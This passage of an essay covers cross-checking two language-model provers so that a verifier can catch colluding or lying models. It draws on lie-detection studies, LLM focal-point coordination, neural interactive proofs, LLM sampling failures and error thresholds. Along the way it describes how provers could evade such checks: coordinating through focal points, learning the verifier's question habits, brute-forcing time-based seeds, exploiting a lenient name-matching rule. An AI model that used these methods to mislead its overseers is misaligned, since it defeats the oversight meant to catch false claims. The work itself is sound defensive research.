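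Suppose that in the triangle game the verifier sends corner 2 to the first prover and corner 0 to the second in only one round in 50, and divides the other rounds equally among the remaining five pairs. Provers who answer red, blue and red lose only on the rare pair, so they pass 98 percent of rounds instead of 83 percent. The verifier then needs 228 rounds instead of 26 to bring their chance of passing every round below 1 percent.

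In the theory, provers can also agree on an answer to every possible question without any effort. People and language models can't prepare that much, so they need a prior to decide which answers to prepare, as well as to guess which question the partner received.

For example, a verifier has 1,000 questions about a lunch and puts the same one to both provers in each round. Ten favourites, all equally likely, make up 90 percent of what it asks, and the other 990 share the rest. A prover's best guess at the next question is right only 9 percent of the time, but ten prepared answers cover nine rounds in ten. If the provers' improvised answers match a quarter of the time, they pass a round with probability

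0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

and get through five rounds 68 percent of the time. If the verifier chose equally among all 1,000 questions, the same preparation would get them through five rounds only about 0.1 percent of the time.

Both provers receive the same question in this example, so neither has to guess its partner's. Guessing helps when no set of prepared answers can pass every check, as in the clause and colouring tests.

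### Pairs of liars and unexpected questions

Psychologists have tested how well people prepare for questions together. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues) describes an experiment in which pairs of people claimed to have had lunch together and interviewers questioned each member separately. According to *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2010), 20 pairs of students really did have lunch in a restaurant, while another 20 pairs took two £5 notes from a purse and had to use the lunch as their alibi. The pairs had ten minutes alone together to prepare, and the researchers promised £10 to anyone the interviewer believed.

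The interviewer began with questions that a liar would expect, such as "What did you do in the restaurant?" The interviewer then asked about where things were ("where were the closest diners?") and about timing ("Who finished their food first, you or your friend?"), and requested a sketch of the restaurant. Afterwards the students confirmed that the spatial questions and the request for a sketch had surprised them.

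The researchers compared the two answers from each pair. On the expected questions, overlap between the answers distinguished liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. On the unexpected ones, it classified up to 80 percent of the pairs correctly. According to Bennett and Bennett's *Say It. Draw It. Act It* (2009), a lawyer's summary of the original paper, the spatial questions identified 80 percent of the lying pairs but only 60 percent of the truthful ones, while the sketches identified 75 percent of the lying pairs and 80 percent of the truthful ones.

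The students' accounts of their preparation help explain the result. Of the 40 liars, 26 said they had prepared a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers. Eight of those 26 had discussed food and drink, but only three had discussed the location and where they sat. After the interviews, 31 liars listed things they had said that might have sounded suspicious, and 14 of them mentioned their answers about the layout.

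These liars failed because they didn't know what answer their partner would invent, not because they couldn't guess their partner's question. When an interviewer asks both people the same things, each can assume that the other got the same question. Vrij and colleagues recommend asking both people the same questions, starting with some that they will expect. Truthful pairs should agree about equally well on expected and unexpected questions, while lying pairs should agree less on the unexpected ones.

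Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, found only 20 studies of what pairs or larger groups say when they lie, seven of which examined expected and unexpected questions. They conclude that lying groups are often as consistent as truthful ones because liars plan their statements together. They also describe an al-Qaeda training manual that has members practise answers to a list of expected questions.

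Most of the later evidence concerns people questioned alone, and it is mixed. *The effect of question expectedness and experience on lying about intentions* compared 43 liars with 43 truth-tellers who described an upcoming trip. The liars gave fewer details when asked unexpected questions. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus and others an ordinary program, and the two groups' answers did not differ in detail or plausibility.

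Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether interviewers notice the difference during the conversation. Sixty students carried out a task on a university campus and another 60 pretended to have done so. Ten interviewers judged whether the students were telling the truth, and unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance. People who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions were unexpected, especially if the questions concerned places and times. A verifier that compares written answers is more like these readers than like the interviewers.

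Reviews of lie-detection methods that make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, also disagree about the size of the benefit. Parkhouse and Ormerod report that a 2017 analysis by Vrij's group found 71 percent accuracy with these methods and 56 percent with standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the analysis combined different kinds of measurement. When they separated the measurements by kind, statistical classification of the answers reached 78 percent and human judgement 62 percent. Vrij's group replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* that both analyses show a modest improvement.

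The restaurant experiment is the closest of these to cross-checking because it compared two people's answers. It shows that unexpected questions can expose people who have planned together, but 40 pairs of students are too few to give a reliable error rate.

### Matching answers without a plan

A liar who has not prepared an answer can still try to say whatever their partner is most likely to say. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices and used the term "focal points" for options that stand out to everyone. When pairs of people can win a prize only by separately naming the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100.

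In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on this skill, using 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Each question came with three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner will choose, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers put the options in three random orders and ran each order 30 times, for a total of 90 runs per question.

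They measured agreement with the coordination index. If n answers include m₁ choices of the first option, m₂ of the second and so on, then

coordination index = Σ over options j of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. For example, if 60 of 90 runs choose "Saturday night" and 30 choose "Friday lunchtime", the index is 0.55. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 for random choices. With five options, the normalised index is 5 if every answer is the same and 2.75 in the example.

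The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, without any extra advice in the instructions.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
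| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agree much more when they are trying to. The models agree almost as much when picking an option as when trying to agree, so two models can give matching answers without colluding. The comparison with people is less clear for the Nottingham questions. Aharon and colleagues write that people still agree more than models there when guessing or coordinating, even when the models come from a single family, but in these averages the models agree about as much as people or slightly more.

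Models from one family agreed substantially more than models from a mixture of families, because their answers were less varied. Mixing people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B lowered agreement. On the Nottingham questions with the instruction to coordinate, the normalised index was 0.87 lower for the mixture than for people alone.

The models often matched each other for reasons that few people would think of. Asked to choose among five years, they frequently picked 1979 because it was the only prime. When nothing stood out, they tended to take the first option on the list, assuming another model would too. People choosing among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario mostly chose Florida. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

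The researchers ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option. At the high setting, it also often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

A hint about what to look for was more effective. With the instruction to coordinate, Qwen's score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80 when the prompt described the model and its partner as people from that city. Provers who can meet beforehand could do even better by agreeing on a rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Focal points matter most for provers that have never planned together, such as two copies of a model answering a question neither has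 prepared for.

Suppose a verifier catches such provers only when their answers to a five-option question differ. If they choose at random, they match one time in five, so three questions bring their chance of matching every time below 1 percent. With a normalised index of 2.50, they match half the time, so the verifier needs seven questions to bring that chance below 1 percent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so the similarity is not limited to multiple-choice questions. If two related models share a mistaken belief, they may agree on a false answer without trying to, and a repeat question would not expose the mistake.

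### From matching answers to predicting questions

Agreeing on an answer is a different task from predicting a question. In the coordination tests, both models saw the same short list and were supposed to make the same choice. A prover predicting a question usually has no list and has to work out what a verifier with a different job would ask. The verifier is not trying to match the prover's guess, and may be choosing questions the provers won't expect. A high coordination index therefore does not show that a model can predict its partner's question.

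A verifier model is probably more predictable to provers related to it. If a prover is a copy of the same model, knows the verifier's instructions, and has the same information about the case, it can generate questions from the same distribution as the verifier.

If the verifier asks question t with probability p(t), a single question written this way matches the verifier's with probability

Σ over t of p(t)²

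This is the coordination index for a very large number of runs, applied to questions instead of answers. For the verifier with 1,000 questions about a lunch, it is about 0.08, so the prover's imitation would rarely match the next question.

The imitation is much more useful for preparing answers. A set of 100 questions written this way has a more than 99.9 percent chance of including all ten that the verifier asks most often, so the provers can agree on answers to them before the questioning begins. The method works poorly for rare questions, because each of the other 990 has only about a 1 in 9,900 chance of appearing on each attempt, and 100 attempts miss any particular one about 99 percent of the time.

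A prover from a different family can also imitate the verifier, but the questions it generates reflect its own tendencies, so it may miss some that the verifier often asks. Aharon and colleagues found higher agreement within families, which suggests that this difference matters, although they measured agreement only on answers. Even an exact copy of the verifier may predict its questions badly if the verifier has private instructions or bases its questions on messages that the prover hasn't seen.

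To measure the index for questions, researchers would need to collect many model-written questions about the same claim and decide when two of them count as the same. "What if the list is empty?" and "How does the code handle missing input?" share almost no words, but one prepared answer might cover both. A prover can prepare for a verifier that asks about a few subjects in many phrasings almost as easily as for one that repeats its questions word for word.

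### A verifier that learns what to ask

A verifier can also learn its questions through training, while the provers learn to answer them. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried this with neural networks in *Neural Interactive Proofs* and compared several protocols, including one with two separated provers that share a goal.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a verifier and two provers form a valid two-prover proof system exactly when their strategies are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers choose the best joint strategy against it. The provers may therefore exploit any pattern in the verifier's behavior, and the proof system must remain valid when they do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day note that their experiments left out some of the more advanced training methods that would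 have brought them closer to the theory.

Their main experiment used Python programs written to solve programming problems. For each problem, the researchers took a correct program and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into another correct one. The typical change was seven characters long. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the verifier, while the stronger GPT-4o played the provers and tried to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained the models on conversations in which the models had earned a reward.

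The two-prover protocol improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11 percent compared with a verifier trained alone. The one-prover protocol improved it by about the same amount, so the second prover did not noticeably raise average accuracy, though it seemed to help with the hardest cases. When the researchers ran the trained models ten times on each test program, the two-prover protocol had the lowest rate of programs that the verifier misjudged every time.

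Both advantages depended on the training method. In another version, the researchers sometimes replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in its training examples. This made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. It also reduced persistent failures for every protocol, and a debate between opposing provers did particularly well.

In a smaller experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the labels on their points. The data contained 10,000 graphs with about ten points each. With one prover, the verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, and adding a second prover did not help. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task. A verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask a single prover for a similar point in the other, and this method is harder to learn with several provers. The result is therefore little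 evidence of whether the provers could predict each other's questions.

The programming experiment may not have tested cross-checking much either. In the two sample conversations from the two-prover protocol, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. After training, for instance, it asks one prover how a loop builds a fraction and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. It can look for conflicts between such answers, but no two answers have to match. Two conversations are too few to show what the verifier usually did.

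Provers trained in this way could learn the verifier's habits, since they practise on its questions. By the eighth round, their training examples include conversations from all the earlier rounds. The verifier's training may strengthen its habits, because it learns from conversations in which it reached the right verdict, which encourages it to repeat questions that worked before. Its reward doesn't directly favour variety, so unpredictable questions increase its reward only if the provers have begun to exploit the predictable ones.

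Hammond and Adam-Day tracked how long the conversations were, whether the provers kept to their role, whether the models followed up on earlier points and how accurately the provers quoted the problem. They did not test whether a prover could predict the verifier's next question or the one its partner received. The verifier asks questions in six of their sample conversations, and in five of those its first question begins "Can you explain". A prover could easily learn to expect that phrase, but it would still not know which part of the program the verifier would ask about.

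## Randomising questions asked in ordinary language

A verifier that has no algebraic encoding can still make its questions hard to predict by drawing them at random from a long written list. Suppose two language models have each read several hundred pages of a company's records, and both report that a director approved all 250 payments to consultants in writing before the money went out, as the company's rule requires. The verifier, a person with a small program, can open any page of the records but has no time to read them all.

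### Listing what can be checked

The verifier starts from the payment ledger, because a list based on its hunches would be easier to anticipate. It writes four questions for each payment, 1,000 in total: who approved it, on what date, what work it paid for and which contract covers it.

It then writes down which answers must be consistent with each other. Two answers to the same question must match. The person named as approver must have been a director on the approval date, and the contract must cover the work. A program can make most of these comparisons instantly.

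The two models could still pass every comparison by agreeing in advance on a complete false story, in which every payment has a real director's name and a suitable date. The verifier therefore asks for a page number with each answer and opens some of those pages itself.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses checks of this kind for a person questioning a single model. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists all J requirements that the schedule has to meet. For each check, the organiser draws one at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

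Random look-ups work well when a claim is badly wrong. If 25 of the 250 payments had no approval, a verifier who checked 27 payments would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one had no approval, the verifier would have to check 238 for the same chance.

### Drawing and sending the questions

The verifier prepares a list of 40 questions for each model:

1. A random source outside the models picks ten of the 1,000 questions as repeat questions, which go to both models.
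2. The same source picks ten pairs of questions whose answers have to fit together. For each pair, a coin toss decides which model gets which question.
3. The program fills each list with 20 decoy questions, drawn separately for each model. No comparison depends on them, but the verifier opens the cited pages for some, so a false answer is still risky.
4. The program shuffles each list and gives every question the same form and about the same length, such as "Payment 117: who approved it? Give a name and a page number."
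5. The verifier fixes both lists before either model answers, then sends them at the same moment with identical instructions, files and tools.

The models may know this whole procedure. Each knows that ten of its 40 questions are repeats, but not which ten. If it guesses that its partner also received a particular question, it is right only a little over a quarter of the time. The decoys help because each model sees its whole list before answering, as with Feige and Kilian's lists.

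Without the coin toss, the verifier might always ask one model for approvers and the other for dates, and each would have to prepare only half of the story. The standard form matters because a slight difference in wording could reveal which questions are repeats, and revealing that single bit was enough to break the colouring test. If an answer looks odd, the verifier can follow it up in the records once both lists are complete, but it should not ask the other model a new question about it.

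### Why a model should not draw the questions

A language model playing the verifier may not choose questions at random, even when told to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for different kinds of random choice, 200 times each.

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers | Share if choices were fair |
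|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| A coin toss | heads | 85% | 50% |

If this model picked one of 100 numbered questions, a prover could guess the choice correctly 78 percent of the time by always guessing 42. When 42 was forbidden, the model chose 37 in 52 percent of its answers. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers.

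Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested a situation much closer to a verifier's. They told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time against a guard that follows this instruction. An attacker who chose the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time against three of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one of the same two servers in 99.7 percent of 1,024 calls.

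Models also sample poorly on tasks other than picking numbers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 sampling problems and compared 100 answers to each with the correct probabilities. The best model produced a plausible sample on 33 percent of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored zero on shuffling lists of up to five items, and shuffling is one of the verifier's tasks here. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions and concluded that language models are bad at random sampling.

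Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are, helps only partly. It raised the best model in *UnpredictaBench* to about 40 percent on the text and code problems. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the model gave one answer such a high probability that only a temperature near 17 would have produced the requested mix, and the highest available setting was 2. Step-by-step reasoning also gave only small gains.

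Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues found that the assistant version sampled worse than the raw version in three model families. In a fourth, sampling got worse at each stage of that training.

Asking for a long list and picking one entry is not a safe remedy either. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked five models to write lists of ten digits, each with a 15 percent chance of being 1. Random sampling would put exactly one 1 in about 35 percent of such lists, but the models usually wrote exactly one. In a test by Gu and colleagues, some long lists of supposedly random digits repeated every ten entries.

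These studies did not cover today's strongest models, which may do better. But the verifier does not need a model to generate randomness, since any computer can supply random numbers. Gu and colleagues found that even fairly small models could use a random number in the prompt to choose fairly among ten options.

Letting a model write code to draw the number is less safe. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the code usually set no seed (the starting value of a random-number generator), and the computer running it gave the same results each time. Telling the model to use the current time as a seed fixed this for the models that followed the instruction. But if the seed is the time in whole seconds, a day has only 86,400 possible seeds, so a prover that can run code could try them all and keep the one that reproduces its own questions. Using the operating system's cryptographic random generator avoids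 this.

### Getting more variety from a model

A model can still help to write the list, since not every question worth asking will come from a ledger. Because models' outputs are so similar, its first ideas will probably resemble those of related provers, so the verifier needs it to produce questions beyond those.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several responses at once, each with a probability, instead of asking for one response many times. Models' responses lack variety, according to the paper, partly because the people whose ratings train them prefer familiar text, even when two answers are equally correct. The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

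They also used questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". Over 100 responses, ordinary prompting produced 10 percent of the correct answers, a plain request for a list produced 64 percent, and verbalized sampling produced 67 percent, or 71 percent when spread over several turns. They also measured how far simulated dice rolls were from the distribution of a fair die, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.926 with ordinary prompting, 0.058 with a plain list and 0.027 with verbalized sampling.

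Most of the benefit in these two tests thus came from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities as well added little or nothing. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request to list everything covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers, and a request that included probabilities covered 87.2 percent.

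Another method has the model invent a random string and base its choice on it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for 16 characters with no obvious pattern. This may add variety, but a verifier should not rely on it for secrecy, because Gu and colleagues found that models favour certain seeds when they make them up.

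Developers can also change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers of a trained assistant to their earlier state, and its gains add to those of verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) train models to produce different kinds of answer on demand.

A model can give varied outputs without sampling them with the right probabilities, so varied questions can still be predictable. In *UnpredictaBench*, a small Llama model gave the most varied answers on a separate creativity test but ranked near the bottom for sampling accurately. It is therefore better to have a model suggest the questions and a program pick among them at random. If some questions should be asked more often, the model can also propose the weights. On five tasks, Jang and colleagues' model stated the requested probabilities with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from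 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 when it tried to sample from them.

### New words for the same question

Rewording is the easiest way to make questions look different, but it hides little because one prepared answer can cover many phrasings. If a verifier has ten subjects and 100 wordings for each, a prover can guess the subject one time in ten, even though it can guess the exact sentence only one time in 1,000. The wordings add 6.6 bits of randomness, but only the 3.3 bits from choosing the subject make a prepared answer less likely to work.

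Rewording can also make honest models disagree. Jang and colleagues varied the phrasing and the order of the options in opinion surveys because this made a model's answers vary more, which is useful for imitating a population. In a cross-check, that variation creates mismatches that have nothing to do with lying, so the verifier should ask both models a repeat question in the same words.

### Mixing in random questions

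A verifier may not want to draw every question uniformly. The largest payment deserves attention, and everyone knows it. Let p be the probability of the likeliest question under the verifier's usual habits, given everything a prover can see. Now the verifier draws a share s of its questions uniformly from a list of M and chooses the rest as before. Any particular question then has a probability of at most (1 − s)p from the usual habits plus s/M from the uniform draws, so

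guessing probability ≤ (1 − s)p + s/M

With p = 0.6, s = 0.5 and M = 1,000, the bound is about 0.30.

| Share drawn uniformly | Highest possible guessing probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.600 |
| 50% | 0.301 |
| 80% | 0.121 |
| 90% | 0.061 |
| all | 0.001 |

Almost all of what remains comes from the habits. Halving the list to 500 questions would raise the second figure by only 0.0005, but getting below 0.05 requires drawing about 92 percent of the questions uniformly.

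The bound requires the uniform draw to be independent of everything the prover sees. It therefore doesn't apply to a repeat question asked on its own, because a prover that knows its question is a repeat also knows its partner's question. The lists of 40 protect repeats by hiding them among other questions.

The bound is also only an average. It holds even if the prover can tell which of its partner's questions came from the uniform draw, but the prover would then guess the others correctly 60 percent of the time. If it can't tell, it is never more than about 30 percent sure of any guess. This is another reason to write both kinds of question in the same form.

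Random questions leave the verifier fewer chances to follow its suspicions, but they provide a guarantee that suspicions alone do not. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove a bound for mixtures of random and chosen questions that holds even if the chosen ones catch nothing. If 25 of 250 payments are unapproved and half the look-ups are random, each look-up exposes a false claim with probability at least 5 percent. About 60 look-ups then give 95 percent confidence, roughly twice as many as are needed when every look-up is random.

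### Measuring how much a prover can guess

The verifier can calculate how much the questions themselves reveal, because it knows how it drew them, but not how much leaks through file names, instructions or wording. To look for such leaks, it can use the guessing test from the discussion of context, in which a strong model sees one prover's full view and 20 candidate questions and tries to guess which one is from the partner's list.

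A guesser can beat one in 20 by favouring candidates that also appear on its own list, since a quarter of that list consists of repeats. The model's score should therefore be compared with the best score anyone could reach from the rules and that list alone, which a program can work out. If that best score is 30 percent and the model gets 38 percent right over 500 trials, the difference is nearly four standard errors, and other information is probably leaking. The verifier should also ask the model which questions are repeats.

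A good score proves that there is a leak, but there may still be one if the score is poor. The guessing probability is the success rate of the best possible predictor, which any particular model can match but not exceed. If the verifier used a weak seed, the test model might fail to predict the verifier's questions even though a prover that had worked out the seed could predict every one. Provers may also have practised on thousands of the verifier's earlier questions, or have more time to think.

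The verifier can make the test more demanding by using several models, including copies of the provers, and showing them many past pairs of lists. It can also plant a known leak, such as one extra word in every repeat question, and see whether the test model finds it. If the model misses the planted leak, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for two models under cross-examination.

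### When honest models disagree

Obscure questions are hard to prepare for, but they also produce mismatches between honest answers. One honest model may treat an e-mail reading "fine by me" as written approval while another doesn't. Even a single model can be inconsistent. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same survey question 50 times, with the same description of the person to imitate, it gave more than one answer in 43 percent of cases. Those were opinion questions, so the figure doesn't apply to questions about company records, but a verifier can't assume that honest copies always agree.

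The verifier therefore has to count mismatches and set a limit. If honest pairs disagree on 5 percent of the questions and dishonest pairs on 15 percent, a limit of 10 percent lies halfway between. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of n independent results strays from its expected value by g or more in a given direction:

chance of error ≤ e^(−2ng²)

Here g is 0.05, and 922 questions reduce the chance of either mistake (rejecting an honest pair or accepting a dishonest one) to 1 percent. The inequality is conservative because it covers every distribution of results between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for these two rates shows that 200 questions are enough if the verifier rejects at 19 or more mismatches.

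The gap between the two rates matters far more than the rates themselves. If harder questions raised honest disagreement to 10 percent and left the dishonest rate at 15 percent, Hoeffding's bound would rise from 922 to 3,685.

The questions also have to be independent, but the four about one payment are not. If two honest models read the same e-mail differently, they may disagree on both the approver and the date. Counting at most one comparison per payment reduces this problem, but it limits the verifier to 250 comparisons, which is enough for 200 but not for 922. Even then, a single ambiguous contract that covers 40 payments could cause 40 mismatches.

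A trial run helps to set the limit. The verifier can put the questions to pairs of models that have no reason to lie, measure how often they disagree on each one, and drop the questions that produce the most disagreement. Cutting the list from 1,000 questions to 400 raises the mixing bound only from 0.3005 to 0.3013, so the questions become barely more predictable. Trimming may reduce coverage, however, because unclear records are a likely place to hide a false claim. The verifier can open those pages itself instead of comparing answers about them.

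However, a trial run can't reveal how often dishonest provers will disagree. The 15 percent in the example describes one set of liars. Better-prepared liars would disagree less often, and a pair that shared one complete false story might disagree less often than an honest pair.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the verifier judges every comparison correctly. If it misjudges a share e of both matches and mismatches, a true mismatch rate r appears as r + e(1 − 2r). With e = 5 percent, honest pairs seem to disagree 9.5 percent of the time and dishonest pairs 18.5 percent. If the verifier kept its limit of 10 percent, it would reject an honest pair almost 30 percent of the time, even after 922 questions. For the same assurance as before, it has to raise the limit to 14 percent and ask 1,138 questions.

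A rule that rejects at the first failure is much less tolerant of errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a verifier that carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time. With 100 requirements, a prover must pass more than 300 checks to limit the chance of the verifier accepting a false claim to 5 percent. If every verifier error caused a true claim to fail a check, an honest prover would have almost no chance of passing them all.

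Judging open-ended arguments is harder than comparing names and dates. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, defend an answer to a difficult multiple-choice question while another, the verifier, challenged it and then accepted or rejected it. They warn that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over, because a model can miss a flaw or reject a sound argument. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder and broader.

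| Prover and verifier | Questions | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, so asking it more questions of that kind would not have helped. Sedoc and colleagues think it lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. When Zhang, Foster and Sedoc told the prover to defend a wrong answer to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted it 6 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent when they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference small enough to be chance.

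These experiments used a single prover. In a cross-check, the verifier can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for short answers that a program can compare, but repeating the check only averages out the program's random mistakes. A program that treats "J. Lee" and "Joan Lee" as two people will count a false mismatch every time, and one that accepts any two names with the same surname will miss real mismatches. Provers who know about the second flaw can exploit it by always naming a director called Lee. The average error rate on honest answers would not reveal this, so the verifier also has to test its comparison rule on answers written to fool it.
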